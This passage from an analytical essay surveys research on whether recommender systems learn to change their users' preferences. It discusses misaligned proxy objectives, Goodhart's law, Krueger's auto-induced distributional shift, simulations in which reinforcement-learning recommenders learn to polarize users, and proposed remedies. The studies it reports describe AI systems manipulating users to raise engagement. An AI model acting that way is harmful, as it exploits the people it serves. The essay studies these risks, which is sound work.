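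Suppose the compilation has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9, while the lesson has 8 and 4. Dana gives enrichment a weight of 30% when choosing and 80% when rating, and temptation gets the rest. The compilation's score when she chooses is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

| What the platform ranks by | Compilation | Lesson | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
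| Dana's choice between the two | 6.9 | 5.2 | Compilation |
| Minutes watched | 40 | 15 | Compilation |
| Dana's rating afterwards | 3.4 | 7.2 | Lesson |
| Worth on reflection | 2 | 8 | Lesson |

More accurate predictions would not help, because a system that ranks by watch time puts the compilation first because it has predicted Dana's viewing perfectly. More data of the same kind may not help either. Large collections of behavioral signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026).

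Ranking by ratings picks the better video, but it can fail too. If the platform shows Dana only the lesson, and a game on her phone has a choice score of 6, she will play the game. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with one author's first Netflix DVD rental, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which the author returned unwatched after four months. They therefore propose maximizing the enrichment of what people actually consume, including what they do away from the platform. For a student putting off studying for an exam, the best recommendation may be none at all. A company that wanted only to benefit its users could follow that advice, but one that earns money for each minute of use would lose revenue.

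Dana could also try to retrain the system herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who refuse tempting items so that the algorithm will stop offering them. By Shirali's formula, if Dana always accepts the lesson, she would have to turn down the compilation more than five times in eight for it to bring in less watch time on average than the lesson. She gives up a little enjoyment with each refusal, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In the model, users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective.

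### What an incomplete objective leaves out

A platform might respond by measuring more than watch time, but its metric will probably always omit some of what people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a designer cares about *L* attributes but gives a system an objective that covers only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. In their model, more of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another.

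The main example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue (watch time or clicks), the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The objective covers only revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure.

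Suppose this feed starts with 3 on each measured attribute and 6.4 each on diversity and well-being, which are unmeasured, for a total value of 18.8. As the system moves resources toward the measured attributes, total value at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The system keeps going because it can still raise the measured score, which is 10 at that point. It ends with about 7.1 on each measured attribute and zero on diversity and well-being. The measured score has risen from 6 to 14.1, while total value has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

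Taking advertising revenue out of the objective doesn't solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four attributes as the objective, and optimizing each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start. Even a system that optimized only diversity and well-being would drive down the other two attributes.

The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because no attribute can fall below zero. The general theorem concerns attributes that can fall further. Write *s* for a state of the world, *U*(*s*) for its true value and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The main condition is that for every level of value *u*, the set of states with

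*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact. Loosely, this means that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason: each further unit of an attribute adds less and less compared with what it costs. If the condition holds, the objective stays fixed, and the system keeps pushing it toward its maximum, then true value eventually drops below any level one cares to name, provided that some omitted attribute has enough room to fall. It makes no difference which attributes the designer included or which algorithm does the optimizing.

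Parts of this describe a feed quite well, because attention is limited, a tenth similar video is worth less than the first, and every known metric omits something. Other parts fit poorly. A recommender chooses from a catalog that other people made, so it can't push its objective arbitrarily far, and engineers change the objective often, as when X cut its weight on replies. Users can also leave, which limits how much the feed can harm them, but someone who deletes the app still lives in a community that the feed may have made worse.

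Referees raised doubts about *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) in reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with the paper. One objected that the assumption that value rises strictly with every attribute was "doing a lot of work". The same referee paraphrased the main theorem as the claim that moving arbitrarily far must do unlimited damage unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing such damage, which sounds close to a tautology. Another thought the setup assumed a general-purpose AI and had little to do with systems that engineers build and test for one task. These criticisms seem fair, but they don't undermine the feed example, which requires only a trade-off and an objective that ignores one side of it. The theorem is a good reason to expect that optimizing a fixed, incomplete metric will go wrong if taken far enough, but it doesn't show whether any existing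 feed has reached that point.

### Does every strong optimizer go wrong?

The optimization explanation is meant to cover any system that optimizes a behavioral proxy, such as clicks, strongly enough. That is too broad even for the simpler problem of recommending the wrong things, before anyone's preferences change.

Proxies for users' benefit can improve. Anwar and colleagues combined people's choices with their ratings to estimate enrichment and temptation separately. In simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, their method consistently beat recommenders that ignored temptation. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes a policy that shows risky but possibly excellent items next to popular ones. If the platform is patient enough, the policy comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and users' benefit, without measuring that benefit.

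Return visits are another candidate. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) model users who leave when past visits have disappointed them and may later come back. As with clickbait, the content that earns the most now may then reduce the platform's revenue later. But retention can miss problems. In the potato-chip model, people keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything, so retention would expose the platform with a moreishness of 0.9 but not the one with 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also watching for sessions that grow longer while the number of users falls, since people with better things to do will leave first.

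Signals better than clicks are hard to collect. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven major platforms. They saw much unrealized potential in signals other than engagement, but also serious problems with the quantity and quality of the data. Surveys produce far fewer data points than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys mainly to check whether engagement is still a good guide to what users value. For instance, if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

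The harm an imperfect proxy does also depends on the kind of errors it makes. Goodhart's law describes the general problem with proxies, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing a proxy depends on how common very large errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are related to the goal. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error, and study what happens to *G* as they select for higher and higher values of *M*.

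Suppose an item's proxy score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves, with variances of 4 and 1. Among items that score above a high threshold *m*, the average true value is then about 4/(4 + 1) × *m*, or 0.8*m*, so raising the threshold by 10 raises the average true value by about 8. Strong optimization of this imperfect proxy keeps increasing true value, although the proxy becomes nearly useless for telling the selected items apart.

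Selecting on a proxy such as watch time can backfire if enormous errors are fairly common while enormous values are rare. If people left a few livestreams running all night in empty rooms, ranking by watch time would put those streams above every good video in the catalog. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that in one such case, where the largest errors tend to occur on the least valuable items, selecting harder on the proxy brings true value closer to its minimum. They call for studies of how common such errors are in real applications. For feeds, those studies would be more informative than another general theorem.

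Frequent correction helps too. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a designer can guarantee improvement by regularly resetting the objective to the attributes that currently matter most, if the system wastes nothing and changes slowly enough for the designer to keep up. In the feed example, the designer would reward revenue and engagement quality at first and stop when all four attributes reached 5. But the designer has to know which attributes matter most, and a referee objected that anyone who knew that could write down the right objective. The objection goes a little too far, since people can often tell that a feed has become too repetitive without being able to describe the perfect one. But it does show that correction requires information outside the metric.

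Users can supply some of that information. In Shirali's model, adding a button that only signals disinterest greatly reduces how far ahead users must look to steer the algorithm. The small effort of pressing it makes the signal credible.

Finally, a system may pursue its proxy only weakly. The feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example does best if it stops halfway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar result for superintelligent systems that could rearrange the world, which are far more powerful than a video recommender. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The result suggests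 that "any" becomes more accurate as optimizers grow stronger, because a safe objective would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. A platform can't tell from engagement alone when to stop, because engagement keeps rising past the best stopping point.

So far, this section has described how a platform can choose badly for people whose preferences stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as static and leave habit formation to future work, and in the two-video example Dana wants the same things after the compilation as before it. A platform that relies on a misleading metric can waste her evening even with no advertiser involved, but this doesn't yet explain how her preferences could change by June.

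## How a recommender can learn to change its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell explains how a recommender could change Dana's preferences without anyone intending it. A company trains a system to maximize clicks and expects it to learn what people like. Russell argues that the system can get more clicks by making people more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so pushing users toward the extremes can also increase clicks. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

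Even if a sufficiently capable system would do this, today's feeds might not. Changing people is hard, and the system might be unable to distinguish the extra clicks from noise, or they might be few compared with those it gains by matching the tastes people already have. A small example helps separate the part of Russell's claim that is arithmetic from the part that depends on facts about people.

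### Ten recommendations

Suppose a recommender has ten chances to show something to one user, and it can choose between two kinds of item. The user clicks on item A half the time, and seeing it changes nothing. The user clicks on item B only 30% of the time, but seeing it once raises the probability of clicking on later items like it to 80%. The expected numbers of clicks are

A every time: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

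B every time: 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

A myopic learner compares 0.5 with 0.3 and picks A, and it does the same at every later step. A long-horizon learner picks B first, because the clicks gained over the next nine steps outweigh those lost on the first. Planning over two steps is enough to favor B, which yields 1.1 clicks against 1.0 for A. Neither learner needs a concept of a preference. The long-horizon learner needs only records in which users who saw B early clicked more in total.

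This calculation doesn't include advertising, and it would be the same for a subscription service or a charity. *Beyond Engagement*, published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, notes that recommenders optimize for engagement whether advertising, subscriptions or philanthropy funds them.

The calculation depends on how much B changes the user. Showing B produces more clicks over ten steps only if the later click rate rises above about 52%. If it rises to 53%, the total is 5.07 clicks against 5.0, and a company comparing two groups of users would need roughly 4,000 people in each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. A large platform has enough users for that. But it also has millions of items, most of which probably have smaller and slower effects than B, and it doesn't know in advance which ones to compare. So noise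 makes the strategy harder to find, but not impossible.

The example also doesn't specify why the user clicks more. Item B might be the first lesson in a good series, or it might have changed what the user cares about, and the learner gets 7.5 clicks in either case.

Predictability matters less here than Russell's wording suggests. The system gains when the user clicks more, and a user who predictably ignored everything would give it no clicks. Predictability helps a system that maximizes clicks only when it makes it easier to find items the user will click. Predictability helps directly if engineers score the system on the accuracy of its predictions.

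### The same metric with an extra training loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems scored in this way. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. It can change who uses the service or what a given user is interested in.

The paper distinguishes three things that people often confuse. An incentive is "present" if a behavior would raise the system's measured performance. It is "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training. It is "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. If some users are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive them away is present, but a system trained only on the next click cannot learn about it. Another layer of training that compares systems over a longer period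 could reveal the incentive. Even then, the system might not pursue it, perhaps because it has too little data to learn which recommendations make people leave.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to the new copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. This outer loop ranks the systems by the same performance measure as before.

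One test was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depends on what it did in the last round:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is like item B because it gives up some reward now for a larger reward later. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current reward, so the learners should have defected.

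The learners often cooperated when there was an outer loop and a large population, but not when the outer loop was removed. Learners that happened to have cooperated earlier were getting better rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop made its comparison after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner now inclined to cooperate probably also cooperated in the round before, so cooperation looks more rewarding than it is. Q-learning, a common algorithm, made the same mistake without an outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make this possible. Setting a system to optimize only for the next response therefore does not guarantee that it will do so.

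As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment in a copy benefits the next learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without the outer loop, except in some small populations, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system put a topic at the top, the user's interest in that topic grew, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks, and the outer loop selected among 20 copies by their accuracy.

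Adding the outer loop made the predictions more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, and it sped up changes in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. The outer loop increased these shifts only among systems with an accuracy above 60%; less accurate systems shifted users less with it than without it. Context swapping didn't help here because the copies of the news service became less alike as their users changed, so a recommendation that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

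Many companies test versions of a ranking against each other for several weeks and keep the winner. This loosely resembles the outer loop, though a company runs far fewer rounds of selection than the simulation did. If a version wins partly because it has changed its users, the company unknowingly selects for changing users, even if engineers trained each version only to predict the next click.

### Learning to polarize

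Krueger's recommender made predictions and was not designed to plan ahead. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines systems that do plan ahead, and describes them as increasingly popular in research and already in use at companies such as Facebook.

They begin with a diagram of causes. The system recommends something, the user responds, the response enters the system's records, and the records determine the reward. This leaves something out. Imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the interests that the records don't capture.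 Recommendations can change those interests, and the interests affect later clicks. This creates a second route from recommendation to reward:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" *learnable* if the system can affect the user's interests and raise its expected reward by doing so. This roughly matches Krueger's idea of an incentive that is present. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. This second definition is useful because it distinguishes a system that changes people to get more clicks from one that changes them by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably,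 so user tampering in their sense is broader than a preference shift.

They then trained a recommender on five simulated users. In each episode, it recommended a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source to one user 30 times and received a reward of 1 for every click. Showing left-wing or right-wing users a source from the opposite side raised their probability of clicking on their own side from then on, up to a limit of 75%. This rule crudely models an experimental finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The table gives each user's initial click rates and the strategy the recommender learned.

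| Simulated user | Left | Center | Right | Main strategy after a period of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% | Right-wing items, then left-wing |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% | Right-wing items, then left-wing |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% | Centrist items |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% | Left-wing items, then right-wing |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% | Left-wing items, then right-wing |

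With a left-wing user, the system went through three phases that nobody had programmed. It spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the user now clicked on more often.

This can increase total clicks. If nothing changed, the strong-left user would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing items. If the click rate reached 75% by the halfway point, the user would click on about 11 of the last 15 alone.

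The centrist is the most informative case. The simulation gave the system no way to polarize this user, and the system recommended centrist items. So it had learned to polarize only the users on whom this worked. It used the same strategy on four users it had not been trained on.

But the gain from polarizing people was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten items and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule did about as well. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. The result could also be reassuring, since a company that banned the harmful strategy would have lost very little here.

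They chose a simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the versions that companies would use, it provably approaches the best possible strategy. Their result is therefore good evidence about which strategy is best in the simulation, but weaker evidence about whether a commercial system would find it. A follow-up master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained systems with rewards designed to polarize or depolarize users. Its author says the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering happens now, or even that current methods make it possible.

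### Predicting a shift before it happens

In both simulations, the researchers specified how users change, but a real company doesn't know this. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tried to estimate it from the kind of data a platform already has on what it showed people and what they chose.

Their method trains a model to predict a user's next choice in two steps. The model first estimates what the user currently wants, then applies an assumed rule for how people with given preferences choose from a list. If the predictions are good and the assumed rule is about right, the estimated preferences are probably reasonable. The model can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a recommender that the company hasn't launched yet.

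The researchers tested this on simulated users because they couldn't have checked the estimates against the truth with real ones. Each user's preference was a point on a circle, and all users started near the same place. The simulation followed an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences, so users drifted toward preferences they expected the feed to satisfy easily. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

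The long-horizon system moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The myopic system had a similar but weaker effect. When users got random items, the paper's baseline for "natural" change, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Carroll and colleagues scored each system on how well its recommendations suited three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if shown random items. They also trained "penalized" systems to maximize all three scores together.

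| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Rounding explains why some totals are slightly off.)

The first column is what a platform would normally measure, and the long-horizon system scores best of the four on it. The next two columns show that it did so by changing what its users wanted. They were content with recommendations that had slightly negative value by their original preferences.

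The penalized long-horizon system has the highest total, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximize that total. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, which leaves it lower than the ordinary myopic system's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would consider it small.

The method still worked fairly well when the researchers replaced the true rules of preference change with estimated ones. The unpenalized long-horizon system's estimated total was 7.17, well above the true 3.36, but it still ranked below the penalized system.

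### What the mechanism needs

These studies and the ten-step example suggest four conditions for a recommender to learn to change its users.

A recommender can learn to change its users only if its recommendations influence them, and there is some evidence that they do. Li and Gao summarize earlier research in which recommendations pulled people's own ratings of items toward the system's predictions. Krueger and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a news story even once made people more likely to believe it. Neither finding shows a lasting change in what people want, though, because the first concerns ratings given just after a recommendation and the second concerns beliefs.

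Some preferences must also lead to more engagement than others. This could happen because there is more content for some tastes, or because people with a strong interest in one subject engage more than people with mild interests in many. If a platform could engage cooking fans and survivalists equally well, it would gain nothing by turning Dana from one into the other.

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified world in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. Write *r*₁ for the average reward per step that the system can get in the long run after changing the person, and *r*₀ for the best it can get without doing so. If

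*r*₁ > *r*₀,

then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the person. In the ten-step example, *r*₁ is 0.8 and *r*₀ is 0.5. The size of the initial cost affects only how long the horizon must be. When the paper puts numbers on the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the first exposure costs the system 100 and each later one earns 100, so influencing him pays from the third step on.

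A recommender can learn to change its users only if its training signal depends on the later effects of its recommendations. Long-horizon training creates this dependence by design, and an outer loop of selection can create it by accident, as in Krueger's game.

Finally, the system needs enough data and ability to find the strategy. Only the more accurate recommenders in Krueger's news service produced the extra shift. Of the conditions, this one is the most likely to become easier to meet as models improve and platforms collect more data.

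None of these conditions mentions advertising, although somebody at the company has to decide whether to train for long-term results.

### How much the simulations prove

One objection is that the researchers built the shifts in. Krueger and colleagues say interests change in their news service "by construction". In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, people become polarized because a line of code makes them. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and that not every real setting will have this property. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a review of research on feedback loops in recommenders, warns that modeling choices strongly affect what simulations find.

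The objection is right that simulations can't show whether real people's preferences move in these ways. But they do test whether ordinary training will find and use a way to change preferences if one exists, and the answer wasn't certain in advance. The researchers built in a way to change the simulated users' preferences, and the systems learned when to use it and on whom.

Only research on people can show whether recommenders are able to change what users want, and that research is less clear-cut. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three ideas in its title as mixed, partly because almost every paper defines them differently.

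A more serious problem for the optimization explanation is that myopic systems also change users. The myopic recommender in the 2022 paper did so, and most real recommenders are myopic. Users can change even without optimization. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reran Krueger's news service with a recommender that chose articles at random, and users' interests still drifted, because people in that simulation grow fonder of whatever they see.

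If a random feed can shift preferences, then finding a shift on a real platform wouldn't show that the system had learned to produce it. Dana could have drifted toward survivalism as a side effect of a system trained only to predict her next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans' second definition makes the right distinction, but applying it to a real platform would require training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect people. In their simulation, the evidence for deliberate-looking influence comes from the second quarter of the episode, when the system kept showing left-wing users items they seldom clicked on. A company could check its logs for a similar pattern, such as a recommender repeatedly showing a certain kind of item despite poor results, just before a lasting rise in engagement.

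According to the 2024 paper, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to benefit from them. But it can also expose harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Lengthening the horizon may therefore remove one harmful kind of influence and introduce another.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more precise remedy than shortening the horizon. They train a system to ignore any benefit that comes through changing the user's preferences. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the shortest path. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but the short way is open only if the person is in the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in. The modified learner calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path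 whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

In the ten-step example, such a system would score item B as if the user's click rate stayed at 30%. B would then be worth 3 clicks over ten steps and A would still be worth 5, so the system would choose A. If the user came to like B for some other reason, the system could respond by showing B.

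In Krueger's news service, this method reduced the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommender more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

The method removes the incentive to change people's preferences, but the system can still change them as a side effect. It is safe only if preferences are stable enough that a system without that incentive will do little harm. This condition fails even in a toy world, where preferences drift under random recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove. The calculation also requires knowing how preferences would have evolved otherwise,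 which experiments can't establish beyond a single step without further assumptions.

A simpler version of the idea is to model what the user wants at the start and reward the system for satisfying that model. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this would serve people badly when they change on their own. If Dana took up politics after talking with a friend, the system would keep recommending recipes. Kasirzadeh and Evans would rather use separate models, though they offer this only as a direction for research. A model without long-horizon training would represent the user, while other models that do plan ahead would represent groups such as content creators.

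The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks whether any choice of objective would solve the problem, and compares eight.

| How the system judges its recommendations | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the preferences the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| By the preferences the user ends up with | Rewards this even more, since earlier objections no longer count |
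| By the preferences the user starts with | Can lock the user into them |
| By the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| By current preferences, with any influence forbidden | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
| By the next response only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
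| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| By whether every version of the user prefers the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Long-horizon recommenders trained on engagement come closest to the first row, and chatbots trained on people's ratings resemble the second. The third row can also go wrong, although it looks safe. The paper borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

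These eight cases make it unlikely that a company could fix the problem just by replacing clicks with a more accurate measure of what users want, because the difficulty remains even when the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly. The examples are very simple, though, and they don't prove that no good objective exists.

Some newer proposals treat influence as inevitable and try to limit it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests "bounded influence", in which a designer compares the user's preferences with a baseline and caps how far the system may move them, both in a single step and in total. The caps might allow Dana's interest in camping to grow slowly but stop a rush into survivalism. This is more practical than forbidding all influence. But the caps, like the formal definition of influence, don't separate good influence from bad, and somebody still has to pick the baseline and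 measure the distance.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and power grids. Their recommender earns credit for engagement and pays penalties for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would have settled without it, and for pushing too hard. In a simple case with one weight for each term, opinions stay under control if

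*d* + *p* > *e*² / (4*x*),

where *e* is the weight on engagement and *d*, *p* and *x* are the weights on deviation, polarization and the strength of the recommendations. If the three penalties all have a weight of 1, the engagement weight can safely rise to about 2.8. Because *e* is squared, doubling it means that the penalties on deviation and polarization together must be four times as large.

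The guarantee does not hold outside this limit. In two of the paper's examples, the mathematically optimal recommendations let opinions grow without bound, and in another no optimal recommendation exists. The result assumes that the system can observe everyone's opinions and knows exactly how people influence each other, which no platform does. Still, it gives "too much" engagement a concrete meaning, and it suggests that adding a small penalty to an aggressive engagement objective may not be enough.

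All of these remedies require a company to give up some of what it currently measures as success. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue in the 2024 paper that avoiding unwanted influence would be hard even for a developer who cared only about users' welfare, and that real developers also face strong economic incentives that often conflict with that goal.

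## What each explanation predicts

Business incentives and optimization could both contribute to preference shifts, but that claim is hard to test because almost any finding would fit it. Finding out how much each one matters requires claims that evidence could contradict.

### Strong and weak forms

The claim that one factor, advertising or optimization, is enough to shift preferences by itself, or that preferences don't shift without it, is a strong one, while the claim that it makes the shift larger is weak.

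| | Business-model explanation | Optimization explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: enough alone | Advertising leads to a shift even if the optimizer is weak | A strong optimizer causes a shift even without advertising |
| Strong: necessary | No shift happens without advertising | No shift happens without a strong optimizer |
| Weak | Given equally strong optimizers, services with advertising shift preferences more | Given the same funding, stronger optimizers shift preferences more |

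Lanier comes close to saying that advertising is necessary, and Russell comes close to saying that a strong optimizer is enough. These claims can't both be true, although weaker versions of them easily can. Advertising and a strong optimizer might both be necessary, in which case removing either would stop recommenders from changing what people want. If either is enough on its own, removing only one would still leave some change.

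Both explanations are hard to disprove as stated. The business-model explanation covers managers' choices as well as revenue, so if a subscription service shifted its users' preferences, a critic could blame its managers. To make the explanation testable, the table limits it to a claim about advertising. The optimization explanation applies to any "sufficiently strong" optimizer, so a defender could say that a system that didn't shift anyone's preferences was too weak. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as strong, for example by setting a level of accuracy and a training horizon.

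### Four cases

Two kinds of funding and two strengths of optimizer give four cases. The predictions below assume the strong form of each explanation, in which its proposed cause is both necessary and sufficient for recommenders to change what people want.

| | Strong optimizer | Weak optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertising** | *Example:* a video app with ads that ranks by predicted watch time<br>*Business model:* shift<br>*Optimization:* shift | *Example:* a news site with ads that lists stories by date<br>*Business model:* shift<br>*Optimization:* no shift |
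| **Other funding** | *Example:* a subscription video service that ranks by predicted watch time<br>*Business model:* no shift<br>*Optimization:* shift | *Example:* a paid newsletter app that lists issues by date<br>*Business model:* no shift<br>*Optimization:* no shift |

The explanations predict different results for the news site and the subscription video service, but the same results for the video app. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are all like the video app, so showing that one of them had changed what its users want would be important, but it wouldn't show whether advertising or optimization was the cause.

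The weak forms predict differences between the cases. Suppose researchers could measure the percentage of users whose favorite subjects changed because of the service, and found 10% for the video app, 8% for the subscription video service, 3% for the news site and 1% for the newsletter app. Advertising would then add 2 percentage points whether the optimizer was strong or weak, and a strong optimizer would add 7 points with or without advertising. Both weak forms would be true, but the optimizer would matter more.

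If the shift were 10% on the video app and 1% on each of the other three, removing either the advertising or the strong optimizer would cut the video app's shift by 9 points, so it would make no sense to ask which of the two was really responsible.

Critics of advertising could fairly object that the first set of numbers may understate its effect. The numbers hold the optimizer's strength fixed, but advertising may be the reason a company built a strong optimizer. If the video app gave up advertising and then stopped investing in its recommender, the shift might fall from 10% to 1% rather than to 8%. The table measures advertising's effect once the recommender exists, which could be much smaller than its total effect. The size of the gap depends on whether companies without advertising would build equally strong recommenders.

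### Changing one thing at a time

Real services also differ in their content and audiences, so comparing two companies may reveal little about either explanation. Changing one thing within a single service would be more informative. The table gives the strong business-model prediction and the usual optimization prediction for four such changes.

| Change | Business-model explanation | Optimization explanation |
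|---|---|---|
| Remove ads for some users | Less shift among those users | No change while the same system ranks their feeds |
| Change the metric but keep the revenue the same | No change | Less shift, or a shift in another direction |
| Lengthen the training horizon but keep the metric | No change | More shift |
| Improve the model and keep everything else | No change | More shift, once the model is good enough |

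Removing ads for only some users is a limited test of the advertising explanation. In an interview with Tristan Harris, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked whether Facebook would really redesign its whole system for the minority who subscribe (Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*). If it didn't, subscribers would get the same ranking without the ads, and the company's incentives would hardly change. Finding no difference between subscribers and other users would then be weak evidence about the effect of the business model.

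Finding a difference could mislead too. Ads are a form of content, so Dana might lose interest in camping partly because she no longer sees ads for tents. People who pay also differ from those who don't. Wiblin points out that they tend to have higher incomes, which makes them especially valuable to advertisers. To test the incentive, a company would have to remove ads for randomly chosen users and also change how it ranks their feeds.

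**Changing the metric.** Suppose a video app keeps its ads but starts ranking by users' ratings instead of watch time. If the shift in what people want disappeared, advertising couldn't be enough to cause it. The managers would still bear some responsibility, since they chose watch time. If the optimization explanation is right, a strong optimizer might also start changing what people rate highly. Revenue is hard to hold constant in this test, because people may watch less and see fewer ads. Running it on a small share of users would avoid most of that problem.

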